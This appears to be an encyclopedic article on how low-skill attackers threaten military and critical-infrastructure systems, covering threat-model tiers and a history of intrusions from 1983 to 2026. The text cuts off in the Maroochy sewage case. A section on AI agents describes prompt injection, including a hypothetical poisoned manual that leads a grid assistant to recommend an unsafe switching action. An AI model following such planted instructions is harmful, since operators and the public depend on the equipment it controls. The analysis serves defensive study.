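# Low-skill attackers as a threat to military and critical systems that use AI

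## What a low-skill attacker is and how the threat is modelled

Low-skill attackers are people or small groups who break into computer systems through known weaknesses, using tools or instructions that others have made. They have been entering defense networks since the early 1980s, and later also entered the networks behind water, power and transport. Most needed little more than a weak password, a flaw with a published fix, or a remote login left open to the internet. Attackers can now ask an AI model for help, and armed forces and utilities have started to place AI models inside their own networks, where an outsider may be able to mislead the models.

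How serious a threat low-skill attackers pose depends on what they can do, to which systems, and from what starting point. Security specialists record their assumptions about these points in a threat model, a description of who might attack, what skill, resources and access they have, and what the defender must protect.

### What a threat model is for

A panel of Pentagon advisers concluded in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that protecting every military system from the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. The panel relied in good part on deterrence against those attackers. A state may hold back because it fears retaliation, but the panel argued that terrorist groups and lone wolves do not respond to deterrence, so the military has to keep them out of its systems.

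American military programs have a set procedure for judging the threat to a system. According to SIGNAL, a magazine on military communications, designers specify the system's type of mission, the tier of adversary they expect it to face, how heavily it depends on computers, and how much harm its loss or compromise would do. They then use these choices to assign a risk category. A poor guess about the adversary can therefore lead to the wrong category.

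AI developers also have to define the attacker when they judge whether a new model would help criminals, and many do so only vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. The startup Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor", and Zhang found that labels of this sort often came without further explanation. Two laboratories can therefore appear to measure the same risk while using different baselines.

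### Skill, money, persistence and access

"Low-skill" describes only an attacker's skill, but people often use it as if it also described the attacker's money, persistence and existing access. Skill is what the attacker can do without help. Money buys tools, stolen passwords and other people's labor. Persistence is how much time the attacker will spend on one target. Existing access is whatever the attacker has before the attack starts, such as an account, a badge or a job in the building.

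STIX, a standard language in which companies and governments exchange reports of attacks, records an attacker's skill separately from their resources, because a brilliant attacker may have almost nothing to spend and a minimally skilled one may have the resources of an organized crime ring. Its *Threat Actor Sophistication* vocabulary has seven levels of skill. An attacker at the "none" level has average computer ability and runs tools without understanding them. The "minimal" level includes what professionals call script kiddies, who use well-known, easily found programs to search for weaknesses in other people's computers.

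Zhang further breaks the attacker down into six attributes: technical ability with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. In Zhang's example, a small cell of homegrown extremists might be short of money and equipment but know its subject well and work patiently.

### The five capacity tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, instead combines funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into a single scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The study is about how AI companies can protect the trained parameters of their models from theft. The researchers accepted that the scale was a simplification because they wanted a rough common vocabulary. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for AI companies' research secrets.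 Each row below describes roughly the most capable operation that the tier covers.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
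| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders start with access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

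RAND's OC scale grades operations rather than the people who run them. A veteran hacker who launches the same attack against thousands of addresses, without choosing a target, is running an OC1 operation, which puts him in the same tier as a hobbyist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine risk models on these tiers. It grades attackers by the highest tier their operations reach, so an OC3 attacker is one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

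Amateurs belong in OC1. Small groups are harder to place. A few friends with OC1 skills stay near OC1, because OC2 requires someone broadly capable in information security. Ten experienced professionals are an OC3 operation and are not low-skill. A teenager with OC1 skills who spends four months on one target doesn't fit the merged scale well, because OC1 allows only several days. It seems better to classify him by skill, as a low-skill attacker with unusual persistence.

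Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 specialists to rate which routes to an AI company's secrets were feasible for attackers at each tier. Exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, deceiving staff, former employees and compromised software suppliers were all rated feasible even for OC1, a low tier, mainly because of human and process failures by the defender. These are expert judgments about technology companies, and a military network may differ.

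RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, but there are a great many low-skill attackers, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For illustration, if p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance that somebody gets in. Repeated attempts on one system are not really independent, because the same good defence stops them all. Independence is a more plausible assumption for attempts spread across thousands of separately run water utilities.

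### Three cases that strain the definition

RAND places insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because robust defense against either requires a comparable investment. The tier therefore reflects how much a defender needs to spend and indicates very little about an insider's skill. A clerk who copies files that his own account is authorized to open is unskilled, but he has exploited no weakness and needed no tool. Because he never had to break in, his case is a poor guide to what outsiders can do. If he uses a colleague's exposed password to gain further access, he becomes a low-skill attacker in the ordinary sense.

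Hacktivists, attackers whose stated motive is political, are harder to classify when a state gives them money or direction. The backing changes their budget and perhaps their persistence, but not necessarily their skill. It may also give them better tools. According to CTOvision's *Consider This Defense Science Board Warning in Light of the OPM Hack*, a blog post about the 2013 panel's report, well-resourced adversaries could offer their capabilities to weaker ones. The practical test is what the group used. A factory-set password is a known weakness even if a state funds the group that exploits it, but if a ministry supplied a flaw that no one else knew about, the operation was effectively the state's. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened.

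The hardest case is the novice who directs a capable AI model. An older vocabulary, STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, describes a low-skill "practitioner" who cannot find or exploit even known flaws without automated tools. The novice with a model also relies on automation, but the older tools did a fixed job, while a model can explain an error, adapt to what it encounters and, if it is good enough, find a flaw that nobody has reported. The operation then no longer fits OC1, even though the person is still unskilled. RAND's researchers scored feasibility as it stood in 2024 and warned that it might change substantially for some kinds of attack.

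The cleanest approach is to grade an attacker by what he could do without AI and to count anything beyond that as uplift, the increase in what he can achieve with AI. Murray and colleagues do this, starting from a baseline in which AI gives negligible help. Moving a novice up a tier whenever his model improves would hide the effect in dispute, because low-skill attackers could then, by definition, never do anything impressive.

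### Networks and access control

Office IT handles information such as email, payroll and documents, while operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Much of OT belongs to critical infrastructure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines critical infrastructure as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Infrastructure operators often cannot shut down a system to install a fix, as an office can, because they have to run continuously, on old equipment, with few chances to test a change. An intruder in office IT can steal or lock up data, but one who reaches OT may be able to stop a pump.

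Murray and colleagues assume that hobbyists are generally unable to attack critical infrastructure, and they model such attacks only at OC4. In their models, the attacker starts in the office network, crosses into operational technology (OT) and then commits sabotage, and must succeed at every step. The assumption is reasonable for that route, but much weaker where an operator has connected a pump's controls directly to the internet, because an attacker can then reach them without going through the office network.

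Militaries also separate their networks by classification. Unclassified networks carry everyday email, logistics and personnel information, and they exchange traffic with the internet through guarded gateways. Classified networks run separately, with their own encryption, and their users hold security clearances. In the United States, the main unclassified network is NIPRNet, while SIPRNet carries information up to the level of Secret. A headline about a hacked military computer may concern a public website or a contractor's server rather than a classified system. Unclassified data can still be sensitive. For example, an attacker could infer a lot about where troops are going from a schedule of fuel deliveries.

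Access control covers any measure that decides who or what may enter a system and what they may do there. Authentication checks who is asking for access, and authorization determines what that person or program may do once inside. Network segmentation divides the network so that entry to one part does not give entry to the rest. For example, an engineer at a power company logs in with a password and a code from her phone, which is multi-factor authentication. Her account can read sensor data but cannot change settings, because the company follows least privilege and grants only the permissions that a task requires. Her office computer has no route to the substation's controls. A thief with her password would still need the code, and even with both could not open a breaker. When people say a system was "hacked", they could mean that any of these measures failed.

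RAND's benchmark for stopping OC1 includes multi-factor authentication, least privilege, sound password practice, access logs and moderately frequent software updates. RAND judges that these measures give reliable security only against the most trivial attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add network segmentation at the third of their five security levels. Both lists are for AI companies, which can update their machines. Owners of old equipment may need segmentation far sooner, and the Defense Science Board recommended isolating military systems that nobody could keep up to date.

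### AI as assistant and AI as target

A language model alone only produces text, while an AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts that let it take actions. The model reads a task and proposes a step, such as opening a file or querying a database. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next one. The agent needs permissions to do this, so it has access to the network much as an employee does. It also reads material that strangers may have written, which exposes it to prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

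Thapa and colleagues note the usual distinction between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. In an attack that uses AI, the target may contain none. The weaknesses are still passwords, software flaws and open logins, and analysts need to find out how many more people can now exploit them. In an attack on AI, the attacker may have no AI and write no code. A misleading document may be enough, and the damage depends on what the AI agent has permission to do.

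Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of AI as a component. A power-grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Thapa and colleagues find the two-way distinction too coarse on its own because it leaves out how such an error spreads to neighboring systems. That criticism is fair for large infrastructure, but the distinction is still worth keeping for low-skill attackers because the defenses differ. Better authentication stops an amateur with an AI assistant and a stolen password, but not an agent that has logged in properly and then follows instructions planted in the text it reads. An outsider who hijacks such an agent gains an insider's access, which amateurs are assumed to lack under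 the definition of OC1.

### The selection problem

Nearly everything the public knows about low-skill attackers comes from cases that were detected, prosecuted or boasted about by the attackers. An amateur who broke in without being noticed may appear in no record. Failed attempts also go mostly unrecorded, so a success rate cannot be calculated from a list of successes. Boasts overstate what attackers did, because a hacktivist gains by claiming to have taken over a power station when he has only reached a public web page. Victims also have a reason to call an intruder sophisticated, because admitting to a weak password is more embarrassing.

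The gap is wider for skilled attackers. RAND's researchers say that only some attacks become publicly known, especially among advanced attacks, where most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Amateurs therefore probably account for a larger share of publicly known attacks than of all attacks. Documented cases can show that a certain weakness once let an unskilled person in, but no number of them can show what share of intrusions amateurs commit.

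Public cases of amateurs with AI help will also be biased toward those who used a hosted model and whose provider noticed their activity. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and publish what it finds, but Zhang stresses that a developer can no longer monitor how people use a model once it releases the weights for download.

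## Amateurs and small groups in defense networks, 1983 to 2026

### Factory passwords and telephone lines

Six young men from Milwaukee, aged 16 to 22, carried out the first widely reported amateur break-in at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They called themselves the 414s, after the local area code, and many had met in a Scout program sponsored by IBM. During 1982 and 1983 they used home computers and modems to enter dozens of systems, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They often got in with common passwords or with default passwords printed in the manufacturer's manuals. Los Alamos said they reached nothing classified.

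An administrator at one of the sites noticed the intruders, left them a message and called the FBI, which tapped telephone lines and traced the calls to Milwaukee. The group had accidentally deleted billing records at a New York cancer hospital, at a cost of $1,500. No federal computer crime law covered the intrusions, so three members pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. House members introduced six computer crime bills that year.

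Markus Hess, a programmer in Hanover, West Germany, is a borderline case because his customer was a state. In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, was investigating a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time when he found an intruder using the laboratory's computers to reach military machines. Stoll watched him for about ten months. By Stoll's later count, Hess tried to enter about 450 computers and got into more than 30, mostly through weak passwords and known flaws. Stoll wrote in 1988 that Hess invented no new methods but kept applying ones that others had documented.

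To keep the intruder connected long enough for a telephone trace, Stoll filled a directory with invented documents about missile defense. The trace led to Hess in Hanover. A letter then arrived from Pittsburgh requesting the documents, which only the intruder should have known about. Hess and his associates had been selling what they found to the KGB, and in 1990 a German court convicted him and two others of espionage and suspended their sentences. Nothing public shows that he entered a classified system. There is also no public sign that the KGB supplied him with tools or secret flaws, so judged by what he used, Hess was a low-skill attacker, though an unusually persistent one.

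A group of Dutch hackers entered computers at 34 Defense Department sites between April 1990 and May 1991, according to *Information Security* (1996), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The period included the Gulf War, and the hackers searched email for words such as "missile" and "Desert Storm". They gave themselves full privileges so that they could return, stored copies of military data on computers at American universities, and edited the logs to hide their visits.

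### Rome Laboratory, 1994

Rome Laboratory in New York State was the Air Force's main center for research on command and control, with projects on radar guidance and artificial intelligence. In March and April 1994, two hackers who used the names Datastream Cowboy and Kuji broke into its network more than 150 times. GAO told a Senate subcommittee that their techniques were fairly common. The hackers planted programs disguised as useful software, and sniffers, which recorded user names and passwords crossing the network. They routed their calls through telephone switches in South America and commercial sites in the United States to hide their origin.

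The Air Force did not know about the intrusion for at least three days, until a systems administrator at the laboratory noticed a file on her machine that did not belong there. All 33 of the laboratory's subnetworks went offline for several days, and investigators confined the intruders to one isolated subnetwork to watch them. By then the pair had copied research data on air tasking orders, the wartime messages that tell pilots about targets and enemy positions. They had also used the laboratory's trusted status to enter a NASA center, Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and several defense contractors.

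The Air Force estimated that the intrusions cost Rome Laboratory more than $500,000, mostly for checking, patching and restoring machines. That figure excludes the value of the stolen research and the costs at other sites. Laboratory officials said that replacing the air tasking project would have taken three years and $4 million if the intruders had destroyed it beyond recovery. An Air Force study concluded that the service had "only the intruders to thank" for the absence of lasting damage. GAO replied that the Air Force did not know whether there was lasting damage.

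Officials suspected a state here too. While investigators watched, Datastream Cowboy copied data from a Korean nuclear research institute onto the laboratory's machines. For a time they feared that the institute was in North Korea and that the North Korean government would blame the US Air Force, but it was in South Korea. In May 1996 GAO told the Senate that at least one of the hackers might well have been working for a foreign country, and that Kuji had not been caught. British police arrested Kuji the next month. He was Mathew Bevan, a young man from Cardiff with an interest in UFOs. Datastream Cowboy was Richard Pryce, a London schoolboy who was 16 at the time of the attack. A court fined Pryce £1,200, prosecutors dropped the case against Bevan, and no foreign employer was ever found.

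Investigators never identified many of the period's other intruders, including whoever entered 24 servers at the US Naval Academy in December 1994 and changed more than 12,000 passwords, and whoever planted a sniffer on two unclassified computers at the White Sands missile range. These intruders could have been teenagers or foreign services, and there is no good reason to count them as either.

### The estimate of 250,000 attacks a year

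In the summary of its 1996 report, GAO wrote that the Defense Department might have experienced as many as 250,000 attacks in the previous year, and that 65 percent of attacks succeeded. Neither figure came from counting hackers, although journalists and officials could easily multiply the two to get about 160,000 break-ins a year.

Both came from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared networks. From 1992 its staff tried to break into military computers over the internet to test how well their owners protected them. GAO gave these results:

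| Stage of DISA's tests | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks | 38,000 | |
| Testers gained access | about 24,700 | 65% |
| The target organization noticed | 988 | 4% |
| The target organization reported it to DISA | 267 | 27% |

The 65 percent is therefore the success rate of government testers, as GAO's chapter on the tests and its Senate testimony make clear. But one sentence in the summary reads as if the figure were for real attackers.

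To estimate real attacks, an analyst can start with the number that military sites reported and work backward. Let R be the number of reported attacks, d the share of successful attacks that sites notice, and r the share of noticed attacks that they report. The number of successful attacks is then

N = R / (d × r).

Defense sites reported 559 attacks in 1995. In tests, sites detected 4 percent of successful attacks and reported 27 percent of those they detected. If the same rates applied to real attacks, about 52,000 succeeded that year. If real attackers also matched the testers' success rate of 65 percent, they made about 80,000 attempts.

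GAO wrote that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active response, but its own numbers give 1 in 93 (267 reports out of 24,700 successes). The ratio comes near 1 in 150 only if all 38,000 attempts are counted, which gives 1 in 142. Even at 1 in 150, 559 reports would imply only 84,000 attacks. Reaching 250,000 would require about 447 attacks for every one reported, and GAO did not explain the extra factor of three.

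The figure of 80,000 is also uncertain, because it depends on military sites noticing and reporting real intruders as often as they do testers. Clumsy amateurs may be easier to spot than DISA's professionals, and spies may be harder. The Air Force ran similar tests and had more success detecting them, which GAO attributed to a larger and more experienced response team. If sites noticed 12 percent of successful attacks instead of 4, the estimate would fall from 80,000 attempts to about 27,000.

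The national estimate of 250,000 also depends on what counts as an attack. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base told GAO that it received 3,000 to 4,000 attempts to access information each month, or up to 48,000 a year. If each attempt is an attack, six such bases would account for roughly the whole estimate. The estimate is probably far too high if only serious break-ins count.

The estimate is best treated as a rough guess at scale that could be wrong by a factor of ten. Reported attacks roughly doubled each year, from 53 in 1992 to 115, 255 and then 559 in 1995, but better detection could explain some of that rise. The test results are much stronger evidence because DISA actually made the 38,000 attempts. It got in 65 percent of the time, and 96 percent of its successful attacks went unnoticed. We don't know how DISA chose the machines, so the 65 percent rate may not hold for the whole department,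 but clearly a great many military computers could be broken into over the internet without their owners noticing.

The same report included a Pentagon chart showing that attackers need less knowledge as the available tools improve. GAO wrote that some tools had become so easy to use that attackers needed very little computer experience. GAO made six recommendations and later recorded that the department had carried out four, including department-wide network monitoring. The department did not ensure enough time and training for its security staff, many of whom were leaving for better-paid private jobs, or show that its incident response could handle the expected threat.

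### Solar Sunrise and the suspicion of Iraq, 1998

In February 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, which had blocked United Nations weapons inspectors from certain sites. While about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier were heading to the Persian Gulf, someone began breaking into military computers across the United States and in Japan. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, is unusually well documented because the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, has published many of the declassified files.

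The intrusions ran from February 1 to 26. By February 25 the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised Defense Department systems. Its list of sites with actual or attempted intrusions included Andrews and Lackland Air Force Bases, Naval Station Pearl Harbor and a Marine Corps base on Okinawa. The intruders used a single flaw in one version of the Solaris operating system to take full control of servers. Pacific Command responded by ordering its network staff to install the current security patches.

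John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the intrusions the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Officials suspected Iraq for three reasons. The timing matched the deployment, the intruders targeted military systems one after another, apparently following a plan, and investigators traced the intrusions back to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to all its field offices, reported that the scale and timing of the intrusions had "raised major concerns" at the Defense Department. The bureau had classified the investigation as secret from its early stages.

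After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reported that the two Californians were 16. When asked why he did it, one of them said, "It's the power, dude." Harvard University, whose computers the intruders had passed through, had handed over its records. A private computer owner had also preserved logs for the Air Force after learning that someone had used his machine to attack military ones.

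All three reasons for suspecting Iraq were weak, and the same reasoning recurs whenever an intrusion coincides with a crisis. A fact points toward a state only if it is more likely when a state is behind the intrusion than when amateurs are. Hamre said that people tried to get into Defense Department networks every day, so some of them were bound to be active during any deployment. A relay in the Emirates shows only that traffic passed through there, and intruders choose relays to mislead. Anyone who tries one working method on military addresses in turn will appear to choose targets methodically.

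Some officials began to doubt the Iraq theory before the three weeks were over. Hamre said that after about the first week they were convinced it was "probably hackers", but the overseas link kept them from being sure. That seems reasonable given what they knew. Still, the uncertainty led the Pentagon to set up a crisis action team, go to 24-hour shifts and spend weeks monitoring and cleaning machines.

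George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate in June 1998 that no one had penetrated a classified system or accessed a classified record. But the teenagers got into logistics, administration and accounting systems, which Tenet called the central core of the data needed to manage forces and send them into the field. Hamre worried most about someone quietly changing such data. If a hacker altered every tenth number in the Pentagon telephone directory, he said, it would take days to work out why calls were failing, and restoring trust in the records would be slow and expensive.

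Analysts can also miss a state's involvement in what looks like amateur hacking. Hess looked like a hobbyist but was selling to the KGB. The Defense Science Board had warned in 1994 that a foreign country could prepare a structured attack under the guise of ordinary hacking, and GAO repeated the warning to the Senate two years later. Neither simple methods nor worrying timing is good evidence of whether a state is involved. A 1999 briefing to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the National Security Archive has published, listed attribution among the problems that Solar Sunrise had left unsolved.

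### Jonathan James and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 1999

Internal memos written in 1999 and 2000 at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, give a rare account of a break-in from the victim's side. The released copies have most names blacked out, but the dates match the Justice Department's case against Jonathan James, a Florida boy who was 15 when he broke in.

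On or about August 23, 1999, James broke into a backup name server, a machine that translates internet names into numerical addresses. The server was outside the agency's firewall and had been online for up to 18 months. He got in through a flaw in its operating system and changed the login process so that he could return without a user name or password. Investigators later found three sniffer programs on the server, two of them active.

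The agency learned of this on October 26, about nine weeks after the break-in, when a Defense Department criminal investigator passed on an unconfirmed tip. An automated monitor produced an alert the next day, but it had detected the agency's own system administrator, who had forgotten the password, tried several times, and then sent it over the network unencrypted. Another warning about suspicious activity on October 30 led to a proper examination, and on November 3 the agency switched off remote access and changed every password. The monitor came from the Joint Intrusion Detection System, one of the improvements the Defense Department made after GAO's 1996 report.

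The server stored only addressing information, but email passed through it. An initial count found up to 6,500 captured messages. A review found that most were fragments of ten lines or fewer from outside senders, and many were bounced mail. In early November someone at the agency had accidentally sent a classified attachment over the unclassified network, and the chief of staff asked whether the intruder had it. The Pentagon's emergency response team answered that the sniffer could capture only plain text, so it could not have taken attachments. Reviewers agreed that the intruder had obtained nothing classified.

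The Justice Department later said that James had intercepted more than 3,300 messages and collected at least 19 user names and passwords, some of them for military computers. Passwords are more useful to an intruder than intercepted email because they can open other machines. James had also copied NASA software used for the International Space Station. He pleaded guilty in September 2000 and received six months in juvenile detention. The agency estimated its direct costs at $5,000 and called the cost of losing the server for months "incalculable".

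The investigators seem to have learned from Solar Sunrise. They noted early that the method fitted a known hacker inside the United States, although one of them suspected several intruders because the machine held different sets of tools. The agency's account mentions no suspicion of a foreign government.

### Gary McKinnon, 2001 to 2002

In November 2002, American prosecutors charged Gary McKinnon, a Scottish systems administrator living in London, with entering 97 computers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Defense Department and NASA between February 2001 and March 2002. He found machines whose administrator accounts had blank or factory-set passwords, then installed commercial remote-control software on them. He said he was looking for evidence that the government was hiding UFOs and free energy.

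Prosecutors called McKinnon's intrusions the biggest military computer hack of all time and put the damage at several hundred thousand dollars. Their most serious allegations were that he deleted files and so disabled computers at two sites. One was an Army network of some 2,000 computers in Washington, which they said was shut down for a day. The other was a naval weapons station in New Jersey, where they said about 300 computers were disabled shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the station was supplying the Atlantic Fleet. They did not claim that he obtained classified information. McKinnon admitted the intrusions but denied causing the damage.

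He said that somebody at NASA eventually noticed him at work and cut the connection. British police arrested him in March 2002. He fought extradition for a decade, until the home secretary blocked it in 2012 because of his health, and British prosecutors then declined to bring a case. No court tested the American figures, but he admitted that blank passwords let him move through military networks for more than a year, three years after Solar Sunrise had put the deputy secretary of defense on alert.

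### Deceived staff, 2015 to 2016

From October 2015, a group of teenagers and young men called Crackas With Attitude broke into accounts of senior American officials, mainly by lying on the telephone. The leader, Kane Gamble, was 15 when he started and worked from his bedroom in Leicestershire, England. The group posed as employees or customers and persuaded telephone and internet companies to hand over details or reset accounts. They entered the private AOL email account of John Brennan, the director of the CIA, which contained a draft of his security clearance application. WikiLeaks published some of the account's contents. The group also took over home accounts of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, and redirected his calls.

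None of this involved breaking into the CIA, although headlines gave that impression. The group did get into a government network in early 2016, when it obtained and published contact details for about 20,000 FBI employees and 9,000 Department of Homeland Security employees. One of the hackers told the news site Motherboard how he got past a Justice Department login that required a second code. He called the department and said he was new and had no code, and the person who answered let him use theirs. This is the hacker's own account, and he had good reason to embellish it. If it is true, multi-factor authentication worked as designed, but he got past it because an employee shared a code.

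The group announced its exploits on Twitter and taunted the victims, so there was no long hunt for hidden intruders. A British court sentenced Gamble to two years' detention in 2018, and American courts sentenced two members from North Carolina to two and five years in prison. The attacks took real skill in social engineering. Patching government servers would not have protected Brennan's email, because a private company held it.

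### A contractor's missed patch, 2026

On September 22, 2026, the extortion group ShinyHunters announced that it had stolen more than two terabytes of data on almost all FBI agents and on people who had applied to join. The FBI's jobs website went offline. *FBI investigating claims that a major cybercrime group stole sensitive personnel data* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the group claimed to have used a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in Oracle's PeopleSoft personnel software. The FBI is a civilian agency, but the case is relevant to military agencies because it shows how far an attacker can get through a personnel system run by someone else.

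Brett Leatherman, the FBI's senior cyber official, later said that a contractor had failed to install a security patch "explicitly issued to secure the platform" (ABC News, *Suspect arrested in FBI hack that exposed employee information*, 2026). *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) identified the contractor as Accenture and the patch as one for PeopleSoft. The FBI removed the contractor.

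Each side has an interest in its version. ShinyHunters gains reputation if the flaw was secret, and the FBI would rather blame a contractor than its own supervision. Both could be partly right if the group found the flaw before Oracle fixed it, then used it on a server that had missed the fix. The FBI is more credible on whether a patch existed, since an agency would hardly invent such an embarrassing detail. If a patch did exist, the weakness was of the same kind as in 1998, a known flaw that no one had fixed, although an outside company was now responsible for fixing it.

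The stolen data matter more than the method used to take them. According to a notice that sources described to ABC News, the group obtained names, home addresses, Social Security numbers, dates of birth and emergency contacts, and the bureau was assuming that every employee's information was compromised. *ShinyHunters says it won't publish FBI data* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes reports that the material included medical records and details of employees in sensitive intelligence roles. Foreign intelligence services and criminals could use this information to find and threaten agents or their families.

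The FBI said that the jobs system was unclassified. ShinyHunters told Sabin that it had also entered criminal justice and personnel services, but the FBI's statements about the breach concern only the jobs platform. An FBI advisory from May had warned that the group used "real or exaggerated claims of access" to pressure victims, according to the Associated Press story *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal* (2026), carried by ABC News. The group said it attacked because of that advisory and demanded a retraction. It blamed the harassment described in the advisory on "other low-skilled threat actors" who were using its name. Within a week it said that it would not publish the data and called the affair a "marketing campaign". That promise gives little assurance, since nobody outside the group can tell how many copies exist.

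The Hacker News' *FBI Arrests Another ShinyHunters Suspect Reportedly Involved in Its Jobs Portal Hack* (2026) listed three arrests made public by October 9, in the Netherlands, Jordan and Pennsylvania. Dutch police had arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man a week before the group announced the breach. If he took part, the intruders were inside by mid-September at the latest. The FBI had published no charges in the Pennsylvania arrest, and an unnamed official told CBS News that other suspects were still free. Nobody has yet shown in court who did what, so the intruders' skill is still unknown. ShinyHunters has broken into many large organizations and is probably more capable than the 414s or Crackas With Attitude, but it belongs in this history because of the weakness it apparently used.

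### Weapon systems under test, 2018

All of these intruders entered office computers, servers or private accounts. No public case shows an amateur taking control of a weapon. The best public evidence on whether an amateur could do so is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed the Pentagon's tests of its own weapon systems between 2012 and 2017.

Testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development. They took control of systems with relatively simple tools and techniques, mostly without the operators noticing. Space War's *New Pentagon weapons systems easily hacked* highlighted a test in which two people got into a weapon system in one hour and gained full control of it in one day. In another test, the team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Poor password management was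 one cause. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several programs had never changed the factory-set passwords on commercial software, the same weakness the 414s had used to get into Los Alamos 35 years earlier.

These tests show that an attacker who already has access may need very little skill for the remaining steps. They do not show that a teenager could get the same results, because the testers were authorized professionals and some began with access that an outsider would first have to gain. Many weapon systems have no direct connection to the internet, although GAO pointed out that they connect to other systems that may have one. Lygaas reported one test in which a weapon system satisfactorily kept out remote users but not insiders, so an amateur without inside access would have failed against it.

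Program officials told GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. That objection is partly reasonable where testers received a head start, but the tests were also short and left out some kinds of attack. GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total. It withheld the systems' names for secrecy, so outsiders cannot check which weapons had which faults or whether they have since been fixed.

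GAO made no recommendations in this report. A Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the department was "continuously strengthening" its defenses. GAO credited the department with starting several programs to find and fix flaws in its weapons. But in one case GAO described, testers returned to a system and found that the program office had corrected only one of 20 known vulnerabilities.

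## Amateurs and hacktivists in water, power and transport systems, 2000 to 2026

Outsiders have attacked civilian equipment more successfully than weapons. Since 2000, a former contractor has flooded parks with sewage, a schoolboy has derailed trams, and hacktivists have overflowed a town's water tank and opened a valve at a dam. But most people who got into operational technology (OT) did much less damage than their access seemed to allow.

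### From a control screen to a physical effect

Water plants, factories and power stations rely on small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, or PLCs. A PLC reads sensors, compares the readings with targets an engineer has set, and switches pumps or valves to match. Operators monitor the process and change the targets on a screen called the human-machine interface. If the owner has put that screen on the internet behind a factory-set password, a stranger who logs in gets the same controls as the operator, even without any knowledge of water or electricity.

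An attacker who can reach a control screen needs a good deal more to cause a particular physical effect. The labels on the screen are often abbreviations that only the staff understand, so he has to work out which pump fills which tank. The controller may reject a value outside its limits, and a pump cannot deliver more than its motor allows. Relief valves and hard-wired cut-outs may act regardless of the controller's commands, and someone on duty may notice the attack.

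Time usually favors the staff. Let M be the time between a harmful change and the harm itself, D the time staff take to notice the change, and R the time they take to reverse it. They prevent the harm if

D + R < M.

If a pump fails in a town whose water tower holds two days' supply, M is about 48 hours. For a set of tram points, M may be a few seconds. An intruder can lengthen D by falsifying what the operators see, but to do that convincingly he has to understand the controller's program and the equipment it controls.

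### Maroochy, 2000

Vitek Boden knew the sewage system he attacked in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, because he had worked for the company that installed radio-controlled equipment at its pumping stations. After he left the company, the shire council turned him down for a job. Between February and April 2000 he used a laptop and stolen radio equipment to send commands to the pumping stations, which accepted them as genuine. Pumps stopped when they should have run, and alarms failed to reach the control center. About 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life.

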